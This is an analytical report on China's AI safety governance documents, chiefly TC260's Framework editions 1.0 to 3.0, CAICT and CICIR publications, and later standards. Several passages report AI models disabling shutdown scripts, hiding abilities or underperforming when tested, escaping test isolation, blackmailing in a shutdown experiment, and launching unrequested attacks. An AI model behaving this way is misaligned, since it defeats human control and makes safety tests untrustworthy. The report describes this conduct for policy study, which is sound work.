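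The phrase "loss of control" has other meanings in these documents. In 1.0 it also appears in a passage about ordinary malfunctions, caused by improper use or outside attacks, in applications such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Edition 2.0 warns about loss of control over knowledge of weapons, which concerns who can obtain that knowledge. Neither passage is about an AI system escaping human direction, so counting the phrase in each edition would be a poor measure of concern about that risk.

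The last part of 1.0 gives practical advice, with ten items for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors and six for the general public. For example, developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, and the public should avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily.

The difference between editions 1.0 and 2.0 is smaller than Geopolitechs suggests, though the guidelines in 2.0 may well be more detailed. Geopolitechs calls 1.0 a "declaration" and 2.0 an "instruction manual", partly because the guidelines in 2.0 contain more than 30 measures in total, but 1.0 already had 35 items of advice. Geopolitechs also presents cooperation through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as a step forward in 2.0, although TC260 named all four in 1.0.

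### Edition 2.0: open models, jobs and human control

In the year after 1.0, Chinese developers released many models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. Sheehan and Singer describe 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks this creates. Framework 2.0 warns that defects in an open model will spread to every product built on it, and that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

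Treating openness as a source of risk was a change for TC260. It had already warned in 1.0 that flaws in a foundation model would pass to the systems built on it, but it mentioned open source only as something to encourage in order to make the supply of AI technology more secure.

The framework's proposed response is weak. It only calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Assessment may catch accidental defects, but it does not stop a criminal who has already downloaded the weights. Alibaba, which Sheehan and Singer name as a contributor, publishes open-weight models. That may have made it harder to agree on a stronger measure, though there is no direct evidence of this.

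The drafters became more specific about weapons, warning that extremists and terrorists might obtain relevant knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. Sheehan and Singer call the discussion of weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

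They also quote a countermeasure, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, that appeared in version 1.0 in almost the same words. It does not fully address the new concern, because a model can still find and explain a document that was not in its training data when a user asks. Developers would also need to control what the system can retrieve.

Version 2.0 discusses social risks more fully, in a new class of derivative risks. TC260's version 1.0 said only that AI might transform traditional industries and views about employment. Version 2.0 states that labour will lose value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly. It also warns that people who rely on AI will become worse at learning, research and creative work, and that some will become emotionally dependent on systems that imitate people. According to SESEC, the class also includes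 pressure on energy and other resources.

Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle, together with trustworthy application. Its appendix of principles for trustworthy AI opens with the same subject, recommending a human control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". The appendix also requires value alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values, according to China Daily.

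The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker cuts off a system when it crosses some limit. Both measures are more relevant to a runaway system than any of the technical measures for ethical risks in 1.0.

Two Chinese experts considered the change important. One of them, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in governance logic and wrote that the Framework aims to protect, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity, as China Daily reported. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so it probably reflects how the regulator wanted people to read the document, but it is not an independent assessment.

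Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. His examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. Version 1.0 had mentioned both, so 2.0 differs more in the prominence it gives them and in its remedies. The newer version covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer treat the Party's priorities among them as an open question.

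### Grading a system

In 1.0, TC260 said that China should grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, but did not explain how. Edition 2.0 has a method. Its drafters grade the risk of an AI system by three factors:

- **Level of intelligence**, or how capable the system is.
- **Nature of the application**, or what people use it for.
- **Scale of the application**, or how widely they use it.

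SESEC lists the five possible grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

Suppose a city's electricity company installs an AI agent to reroute power after a fault. The nature of the application supports a high grade, because electricity is critical infrastructure and a mistake could cut off hospitals. The level of intelligence also supports a high grade if the agent diagnoses the fault, plans a series of switching operations and carries them out before an engineer checks them. The scale is large but local, covering perhaps two million people. Given all three factors, a grade of "major" seems about right.

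Changing a single factor could change the grade. If the company running the national grid used the same agent everywhere, there would be a good case for "extremely serious". If the agent could only recommend each operation to an engineer, "considerable" might be enough. If the electricity company used the same underlying model to answer questions about bills, the risk would probably be low or moderate. Another grader could reasonably put any of these one level higher or lower. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard.

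In this example, the same model receives very different grades depending on what it is used for. That makes sense for most products, but it poorly suits some of the dangers that foreign researchers want to discuss with China. A very capable model still in the laboratory would score high on intelligence but has no public application and almost no users, yet it could deceive its testers or escape the test environment.

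TC260 came closer to grading the model itself in 2024, when it proposed registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. The grading principle in 3.0 does leave some room for other factors, because its list of application, level of intelligence and scale ends with the character *deng* (等), which here means roughly "and so on".

### Edition 3.0: agents, robots and self-improvement

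The preface to 3.0 begins by describing AI's shift over the previous year from answering questions to carrying out tasks, in products that included personal assistants and phones with built-in agents. TC260 warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world.

In the preface's most striking passage, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and says that this calls for attention and vigilance. Foreign researchers who worry about an "intelligence explosion" have much the same process in mind. However, the preface sets no limit on self-improvement and contains at most an indirect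 request that developers address it.

The principles also give more space to extreme outcomes than those in 1.0. TC260 promised in 1.0 to take timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and in 3.0 it added risks to human survival and development. The principle on preventing loss of control, which dates from 2.0, now singles out uncontrollable behavior by agents as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

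TC260 also calls for active research on consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks. A foreign researcher could quote this sentence when proposing a joint project with a Chinese institute, but it commits nobody to adopt such norms. TC260 does not define "catastrophic" there or specify whose consensus it wants. The principle on loss of control mentions building international consensus, however, so TC260 probably meant more than a domestic agreement.

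The principles also changed on international institutions. In 1.0, TC260 supported an international AI institution within the UN framework. The cooperation principle in 3.0 names the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative and open platform. In 2025, Geopolitechs expected this new organisation to represent China and its allies internationally while the CAC concentrated on domestic regulation.

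#### Reports of models that misbehaved

In 1.0, TC260 classed loss of control as a future ethical risk. In 3.0, it discusses the same kind of behaviour among the inherent risks of models, near its discussion of hallucination. It writes that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

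A box gives examples from what TC260 calls industry reports. Some models kept working after receiving a shutdown command by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and, to get a better assessment, deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from isolation and broke into real outside systems.

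TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. The examples of resisting shutdown are a particular problem for the "one-click control" that TC260 had suggested a year earlier, since a switch is of little use if the model can disable it. Developers would need to put the switch where the model cannot reach it.

The box is good evidence that the drafters take these incidents seriously enough to put them in an official document. It names no model, company or report, so it is weak evidence about the incidents themselves. It also does not establish that Chinese evaluators have seen such behaviour in Chinese models, which someone meeting the drafters could usefully ask about.

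In another box, on cyberattacks, TC260 writes that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own, got past the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks. The accompanying text describes an agent that breaks the rules while pursuing a legitimate goal and begins an attack that no person asked for. In 1.0, TC260 had discussed AI in cyberattacks mainly as a tool for human attackers.

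#### Agents and embodied AI

Agents and embodied AI each have their own heading under application risks. TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from the task or has its goal hijacked.
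- **Tools.** The agent relies on a tool or plug-in that an attacker has taken over, or acts on false data that a tool returns.
- **Memory.** The agent stores something it should not, remembers it wrongly, or lets an attacker alter or steal its memories.

Most of these are familiar security problems. A company could work on all four without taking a view on whether AI might escape human control, so they may be an easier subject for a first meeting with Chinese engineers.

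TC260 is concerned that errors in embodied AI can cause physical harm. Glare, a blocked view or a false signal can mislead a robot's sensors, and a model that hallucinates may then injure someone in an operating theatre or on a road. TC260 also considers robots that provide care or company, since people may become emotionally dependent on them and it may be unclear who is responsible for an accident. When many machines work together, as in a warehouse or a fleet of drones, one machine's failure can spread to the rest.

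Wen Yuheng, of the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the additions in an interview that China Daily published. Wen argued that the internet mostly carried information from the real world into a virtual one, whereas agents' actions in the virtual world now affect the real one. Wen also said that regulators may use the voluntary Framework as a guide.

Another appendix sets out a framework for managing the risks of agents. It is nine pages long in the Chinese version, more than the appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI combined, which suggests that the drafters expect most of the practical work over the next year or so to concern agents.

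#### Safeguards and testing

TC260 criticises the safeguards of both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and nobody can patch every copy. Criticising both suits China, whose companies publish many open models, but both criticisms are fair.

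Better safeguards would depend partly on better testing, which two people from bodies that helped draft 3.0 discussed in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. The tests should change as the technology does.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data centre, was more candid about the gaps. Wang said China still urgently needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. This is more persuasive than most official comment on the Framework, because officials have little reason to invent weaknesses in a system their own agency runs. The need for third-party checks also helps explain why testing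 bodies such as CAICT would want a role.

### Innovation, content control and chips

Foreign readers often focus on the passages about weapons and loss of control. The same documents put innovation first, treat political content as a safety matter, and criticize other countries' export controls.

In the opening paragraph of its principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), right after urging equal weight for development and security. The two are hard to reconcile if taken literally. In 1.0, TC260 had likewise called for both equal emphasis and priority for innovation. The first principle in 3.0 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new technology under supervision, with room to make mistakes and correct them. Sheehan and Singer judge that China currently gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

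Some of the framework's content control appears in its lists of risks. In version 1.0, TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" from AI-generated content and warns of "cognitive warfare", in which people use AI to spread false news, interfere in another country's affairs and shape public values. The technical responses include more research on detecting AI-generated content.

Elsewhere, political content is easier to overlook because the language is technical. TC260 explains in 3.0 that an attacker can insert malicious instructions to get a model past its guardrails. Western researchers call this a jailbreak and often illustrate it with a request for help making a weapon. TC260 describes the harm as the output of "illegal information", which in China can include political speech. A stronger guardrail could block both weapons requests and political speech, so foreign researchers who want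 to help Chinese colleagues prevent jailbreaks may have to decide whether they are comfortable with that. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date and do not expect this to change.

In both 1.0 and 3.0, TC260 complains about export controls, accusing certain countries of using unilateral coercive measures to hold back development and maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain. By 3.0, it had added "technological monopoly" to the accusation and had added services to the list of what China might lose, alongside chips, software and tools. TC260 names no country, but American controls on advanced chips are presumably the main target. In 1.0, it also told developers who provide models abroad to comply with export control requirements, so it did not object to such controls in general.

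Framework 1.0 proposes open-source technology and the joint development of chips, frameworks and software as part of the remedy. In both editions TC260 classes the supply problem as an inherent risk of AI, although a foreign government's export policy is not a property of the technology. In 3.0 the same class includes deceptive models, which an American official might cite as evidence of shared concern, and the complaint about export controls appears two pages later.

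## What CAICT and CICIR publish about AI risk

Both institutes write about AI that escapes human control, but for different readers. CAICT writes mainly for companies that build or use AI, and most of its advice is practical. CICIR writes for people who follow great-power relations, and it treats AI as one issue among others in that field.

### CAICT's report for 2025

In January 2026 CAICT published its *AI Safety and Security Governance Research Report (2025)*, a Chinese-language guide for industry. In the preface it thanks 12 organisations for their help, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, two telecommunications operators, a bank and a coal research institute.

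CAICT argues that governments around the world have turned from broad worries about AI to the specific hazards that stop companies from using it. As evidence, it points out that in February 2025 France renamed the AI "safety" summit an "action" summit and the British AI Safety Institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. On this view, safety is worthwhile because it lets AI spread through the economy, a natural position for an institute of the industry ministry.

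CAICT divides risks by source into "endogenous" risks, which arise from the technology, and "derivative" risks, which arise from its use. It therefore has no separate class for application risks, whereas TC260 does in the Framework.

The first endogenous risks CAICT describes come from training data. It cites researchers at Tsinghua University who put the contamination rate of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models at 46.6 per cent. Other risks are side effects of greater ability, such as hallucination and behaviour that developers did not predict. CAICT also warns that attackers are gaining on defenders, since anyone who can type a sentence can try to get a model to break its rules.

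Derivative risks range from software faults to social harm. Ollama, a program for running models such as DeepSeek's on private machines, left a network port open by default without checking who was connecting. CAICT also cites the American couple who sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide, and an age-discrimination suit over recruitment software made by Workday. For harm to society as a whole, it reports that the news app Jinri Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024.

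This evidence is uneven. Lawsuits are allegations, and a platform's count of what it blocked does not show how much it missed. CAICT's own evidence comes from hallucination tests, in which language models gave false output more than 10 per cent of the time and models that also handle images or sound did so more than 30 per cent of the time. CAICT does not describe the test questions alongside these figures, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter a hallucination.

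### Models that resist and deceive

CAICT treats loss of control as a consequence of AI models becoming more capable. It cites Palisade Research, an American non-profit, which found that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests even after being explicitly told to allow it. CAICT adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of an experiment in which it faced shutdown. Some other models behaved more safely in tests than in real use.

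CAICT relies on an American magazine about technology in universities for the blackmail figure, although Anthropic ran the experiment. It names the American models but identifies the ones that behaved better in testing only by size, from 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. These probably included Chinese models, since DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. A foreigner who wants to ask CAICT about deceptive behaviour in Chinese models could start with the unnamed models.

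Weapons receive very little attention. CAICT mentions biological and chemical weapons mainly as an example of a risk whose probability a company cannot easily calculate.

After 40 pages on guardrails, watermarks and audits, CAICT writes on the last two pages that AI may come to exceed human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that it is very uncertain whether such a system would act in line with humanity's core interests. The remedies it offers are general, such as research on "safety by design" and more international cooperation. The worry seems sincere, but CAICT does not yet seem to know how to turn it into advice.

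### Advice to companies

CAICT calls its scheme "two horizontals and three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are development, deployment and use, so a company should have both rules and technical defences at each stage.

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its customers. Its managers would first approve written rules, appoint a specialist team and decide which risks to accept. Its engineers would test candidate models on banking questions and run the best one on the bank's own machines, because CAICT recommends local deployment in sensitive fields such as finance and medicine. They would add filters for banned keywords and for the meaning of requests, and if the chatbot could act as an agent, they would limit what it may do. After launch, the bank would label the chatbot's output as AI-generated, watch for faults and reassess the risks after any major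 change. The Postal Savings Bank of China, one of the organisations CAICT thanks, already combines a keyword filter with a small model that checks both input and output.

These measures would help against leaked records and abusive replies, but they would do less about a deceptive model, which might deliberately behave well during the bank's tests. CAICT suggests addressing deception with methods from foreign laboratories and research groups. Testers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. They can also set traps that look like routine tasks, or monitor the model's written reasoning along with its answers.

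CAICT also wants developers to decide in advance how much frontier risk they will accept. Its example is the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, but the four risk areas CAICT lists and the rule against deploying any model above medium risk come from the first version, from 2023. CAICT clearly reads a lot of foreign safety policy, so a visitor probably doesn't need to explain the basics, but it would be wise to check that both sides are discussing the same document.

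Some of the advice would bring work to CAICT. It includes common safety tests, voluntary pledges, a shared vulnerability database and formal risk management. CAICT helped launch a set of tests, drafted a pledge, is building a database and leads the drafting of an industry standard on risk management. The advice may still be good, but a company that followed all of it would deal with CAICT in all four areas.

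### What changed from earlier CAICT papers

CAICT names four forerunners to the report, beginning with a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. An older CAICT white paper, which DigiChina translated in 2019, already raised the worry about AI escaping control, but it drew on Asimov, Hawking and Musk. Seven years later, CAICT could cite much better evidence, from experiments on named models.

CAICT's published tests, by contrast, narrowed for a time. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, compared several rounds of CAICT's safety benchmark in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The first round, in April 2024, included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only on hallucination.

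Another recent CAICT report puts frontier risks in a separate category. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT divides them into "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. Its example of self-awareness is a conversation between AI agents in a non-human language. That is a weak example, because two programs don't need to be aware of anything to exchange signals that people cannot follow.

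### CICIR's essay of 13 May 2026

On the day President Trump arrived in Beijing, a research group at CICIR's Institute of American Studies published *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), a long essay on how China and the United States could live together. The group begins with a quotation from Xi Jinping and argues that an old international order is collapsing before a new one exists. It notes that the most recent changes of order came after great wars, and that relations between the two countries have reached a "strategic stalemate". It proposes a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", a phrase adapted from nuclear arms control.

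AI is a small part of this argument. *How China and the US can coexist peacefully*, Shi's report for the South China Morning Post, gives more weight to the group's warnings that conflict is becoming more likely and that Washington's stance on Taiwan is a catastrophic risk.

The best account of the AI passage is in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CICIR's reasoning has three steps:

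1. General-purpose AI is advancing quickly, and managing its risks has become a global issue. CICIR cites the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, and gives Anthropic's Mythos model as a case in point.
2. Loss of control over AI could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, information, financial and social domains.
3. Only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards an effective system of governance.

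The first step is sound, and the report CICIR cites for it is helpful because Western researchers already use it. Mythos is a less helpful example for the second step. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities independently. That makes it dangerous if misused, but a model that attacks what its user tells it to attack is still under that user's control.

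The third step is half right. Chinese and American companies do build most of the leading models, so rules that neither government accepted would achieve little. But Britain was able to bring both countries to its AI safety summit in 2023. CICIR's claim also fits awkwardly with China's official support for the United Nations as the main forum, unless CICIR means that the two countries should lead work there. In its own report, CAICT gives first place to the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

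Xi used the phrase "constructive strategic stability" with Trump on 14 May, a day after CICIR published it. Trump endorsed it and the White House confirmed it, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026), a notice from a Tsinghua research centre. A president is unlikely to adopt a phrase from an essay published the day before, so CICIR presumably knew that Xi would use it. Perhaps CICIR had proposed the phrase earlier in an internal paper, or perhaps an official asked it to introduce the phrase before the summit. Either way, CICIR was close to the summit preparations. This does not show that anyone senior had approved the paragraph on AI.

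### Rivalry in other CICIR essays

CICIR's researchers also write under their own names, often for foreigners, and in these pieces AI looks more like a contest.

Three weeks after the summit, Li Yan, the director of CICIR's president's office, returned to Mythos in an English essay, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li Yan, 2026). Li points to the concentration of power in a few technology giants and warns that competition between states may intensify, but thinks China can play a constructive role. CICIR's America specialists had used the model as an example of a shared problem, and it was now also an example of American companies' power.

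Two older pieces on the same website, China-US Focus, put less emphasis on shared risk. In January 2024 Li Zheng, an assistant research professor at CICIR, accepted that nobody could accurately predict all the risks and benefits of AI, but the site's summary of the piece ends with the point that no one can risk falling behind in international competition. In August 2023 another CICIR researcher, Han Liqun, criticised President Biden's restrictions on American investment abroad and urged other countries to be wary of American "duality and changeability".

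These summaries are only two or three sentences long, and editors may have written them. They also predate the two governments' first AI talks, in May 2024. They are therefore better evidence of what CICIR's authors chose to write about than of their full views. Still, a foreign reader who knew only the May 2026 essay would think the institute more cooperative than it is.

### The minister of state security

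If CICIR belongs to the MSS, its researchers' views on AI should bear some relation to those of the minister, Chen Yixin. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released edition 3.0 of the Framework, Chen published an article on AI in a magazine run by the CAC.

Chen begins with Xi's instructions, as CICIR's research group did. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates a passage in which Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. Chen then describes six risks, which JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, reproduced the next day:

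- **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk.
- **Cyberattacks.** Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which AI finds weaknesses and links them into attacks, endangering China's critical infrastructure.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and careless Chinese users enter sensitive material into foreign products.
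- **Monopoly.** Some countries use trade blacklists, technology controls and closed-source models to hold others back.
- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, and the law has fallen behind.
- **War.** The side with better algorithms can see, judge and strike more precisely.

Loss of control is not one of the six headings. Chen comes closest to it when he discusses open-source agents such as the "lobster" tool that became popular in early 2026, but there he worries that an outsider could take over a user's device.

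This is easy to miss in foreign coverage. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, includes Chen's warning about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but he was worried about what other countries and organisations could do with such models, which is a different problem from a model that nobody controls. The same story quotes Xi's statement in July that AI should "always remain under human control", so the leadership has not dismissed the subject. Chen may have kept to his ministry's business.

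CICIR's research group sees Mythos as a reason for China and the United States to lead together, while Chen, the minister, sees it as a reason to strengthen China's defences. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants tighter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, specific laws, and more research on chips and software. He also calls for fair and open international rules, but in the same sentence promises to oppose "hegemonism and technological barriers". The individual essays by CICIR's staff are closer to Chen's position than the group essay is.

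The difference may be due to timing, since the research group wrote for a summit that both governments wanted to succeed, while Chen wrote for Chinese officials in a regulator's magazine. CICIR may also have some freedom to develop its own arguments, or the state may find it useful for an institute to sound friendlier than a minister. A single comparison is not enough to tell which explanation is right. But the minister's own article is evidence against treating CICIR's essay as the MSS's policy on AI.

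### Bylines, outlets and language

| Text | Byline | Outlet | Language | Main concern about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT report, January 2026 | The institute | CAICT's numbered series | Chinese | Hazards that hold back industrial use |
| CICIR essay, May 2026 | Research group of one CICIR department | CICIR paper | Chinese | Loss of control in five domains |
| Li Yan, June 2026 | Personal, with CICIR post | China-US Focus | English | Powerful companies and sharper rivalry |
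| Li Zheng, January 2024 | Personal, with CICIR post | China-US Focus | English | Falling behind other countries |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Personal, with Party and government posts | CAC magazine | Chinese | Political security, cyberattack and espionage |

An institutional byline usually carries more weight than a personal one, because more people have had a chance to object. In its copyright notice, CAICT tells readers to credit CAICT, and it includes no disclaimer separating its views from MIIT's. But the report is number 202510 in a series rather than a special announcement, and in the same month CAICT issued a companion report on the growth of the AI industry as number 202516.

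A report's cover also doesn't always show who wrote it. ChinAI found that a slide version of the safety report had four authors with affiliations to CAICT, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. This is some evidence that officials helped write it, but not that either ministry approved it.

CICIR's essay is credited to one department's research group, a narrower byline than that of CAICT's report. Li Yan's senior post makes the June essay worth reading closely, but it is a personal article and not the institute's position. Chen's article has the highest status of the five because he runs a ministry, though it is not a regulation.

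CICIR's journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, also publishes work by outside scholars. Tsinghua professor Da Wei and a doctoral student wrote its article on "constructive strategic stability", which CISS announced on 22 May.

The language of a text roughly indicates its intended readers. CICIR published its group essay in Chinese, so its first audience was probably Chinese officials and scholars, even if the authors expected the American delegation to hear of it. Individual words in the English version may not match the original exactly, because the AI model Claude translated it and the newsletter Sinocism edited it. Li Yan and Li Zheng reached English readers directly and may have chosen their arguments with them in mind.

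AI Safety in China introduces the CICIR essay and several by university scholars with a reminder that such views do not reflect official policy. This is correct, but the same reminder covers both professors and an institute that very likely belongs to the intelligence ministry, so it is little help in judging how close each source is to the government.

### What the institutes send upward

All these authors knew that foreigners might read their work. CICIR also writes internal reports for the government. If the May 2026 essay had an internal companion, it might repeat the passage on loss of control. It might equally present talks on AI as a way to slow American companies down, or leave AI out altogether.

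In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding observes that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results don't name the models. CAICT knows which models they were, and MIIT could presumably find out by asking.

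## What followed in standards, model tests and company pledges

Besides publishing views on AI risk, TC260 drafts standards, and CAICT tests models and collects safety pledges from the companies that build them. Comparing this work with the earlier texts helps show which worries led to action. CICIR does none of this work, so its essays cannot be checked in the same way.

So far, Chinese authorities have issued binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and on AI companions. TC260's warnings about weapons and loss of control have led mostly to plans, research and voluntary guidance.

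### From the Framework to standards

In January 2025, four months after edition 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 published a draft plan, the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), and invited comments until 21 February. The plan matches existing and future standards to the Framework's risks. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) lists seven types of risk. Three are inherent, in models and algorithms, data, and systems, and four come from applications, in network, physical, cognitive and ethical security.

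This is the most direct link between the Framework and China's standards, because TC260 itself made the connection. But much of the work in the plan was older than the Framework, and the plan was partly a reorganization of what TC260 had already done. The committee had already published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, a technical document and three practice guides. It is very unlikely to have produced 12 standards in four months, since the recommended standard on generative AI services took almost a year to go from national draft to final version.

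TC260 was also developing one mandatory standard at the time, presumably the one on labelling AI-generated content. That standard took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). Sheehan and Singer cite the labelling standards as a sign that China has begun to turn the Framework into binding requirements. The timing is consistent with this, but the CAC proposed the labelling standard and might have done so without the Framework, because it has its own reasons for wanting labels, such as controlling what circulates online.

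Risk grading is a better example of the Framework's influence. TC260 set out a grading method in edition 2.0 and ten days later began recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard. In April 2026 it put the grading of AI applications first in its list of priorities for the year, as AI Safety in China (2026) reported. The drafters had not finished by that month, so it is too early to say how much of the original method will survive.

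Other documents came out too soon after edition 2.0 of the Framework to have resulted from it. On 22 September 2025, a week after that edition, TC260 released a practice guide on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. The guide does follow up edition 1.0, in which TC260 had called for emergency plans. But a week is too short to write and approve such a guide, so the committee must have been working on it while others finished 2.0.

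The most recent guide covers AI browsers, in which an AI system can read web pages and sometimes act for the user. TC260 consulted on a draft from 29 July to 12 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on AI Browser Security Practice* (2026) says the draft clarifies the "security obligations" of browser providers, but a practice guide creates no legal obligations by itself.

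| Date | Document or step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Voluntary |
| January 2025 | Draft AI Safety Standards System | Plan, not binding |
| September 2025 | Labelling standard takes effect | Binding |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | Practice guide on emergency response | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | Call for drafters of a risk-grading standard | Not binding; standard unfinished in April 2026 |
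| November 2025 | Standard on generative AI services takes effect | Recommended, but useful for registering a service |
| 2026 | Rules on AI companions | Binding |
| May 2026 | Opinions on AI agents | Government policy; most duties depend on further rules |
| July 2026 | Draft practice guide on AI browsers | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Voluntary |

Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. They expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Partly because of this record of producing domestic standards, they also think TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. That seems right, although the record is less impressive without the older standards and the CAC's labelling project.

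TC260's new working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards at its second plenary of 2026, held in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended. MIIT's AI committee, MIIT/TC1, had published its own guide to safety governance standards in July 2025 for the sectors that MIIT oversees, as CAICT's January 2026 report notes. A company could therefore face two sets of AI safety standards, each backed by a different regulator.

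### Weapons and loss of control in the rules

The Framework's passages on weapons knowledge and loss of control do not seem to have led to any binding requirement. No known Chinese standard or rule requires developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or would resist shutdown.

An early draft of TC260's technical document on generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the first draft of the national standard based on that document, a more official text, omitted them. The drafters may have thought the risks too remote, or wanted only requirements that a provider could check. Providers can compare a chatbot's answers with a question bank, but in 2024 there was no agreed way to test for deception.

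The January 2025 plan did not necessarily fill the gap. In edition 1.0, TC260 had classed weapons under "real-world" risks and loss of control under "ethical" risks, which are both among the seven types that the plan matched to standards. But a standard on discrimination would also count as addressing "ethical" risks, so a standard listed under that heading may have nothing to do with loss of control.

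Standards planners have certainly thought about these subjects. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, put "frontier risks in technical standards plans" among the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which covered January to March of that year. A year later, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory told the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group that it should anticipate frontier risks. Yet the six priorities that TC260 published four days afterwards did not name weapons or loss of control. They were:

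- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate people
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information.

Standards on AI agents and guardrails could well address both risks, depending on the clauses the drafters write. For example, a guardrail standard might require a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and an agent standard might require a shutdown control that the agent cannot access.

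Other official documents do not go much further. TC260's emergency guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, and the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". It appears to be the first central government policy document to make the point explicitly, according to AI Safety in China. However, the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI-driven risks, and developers have no duty to implement it.

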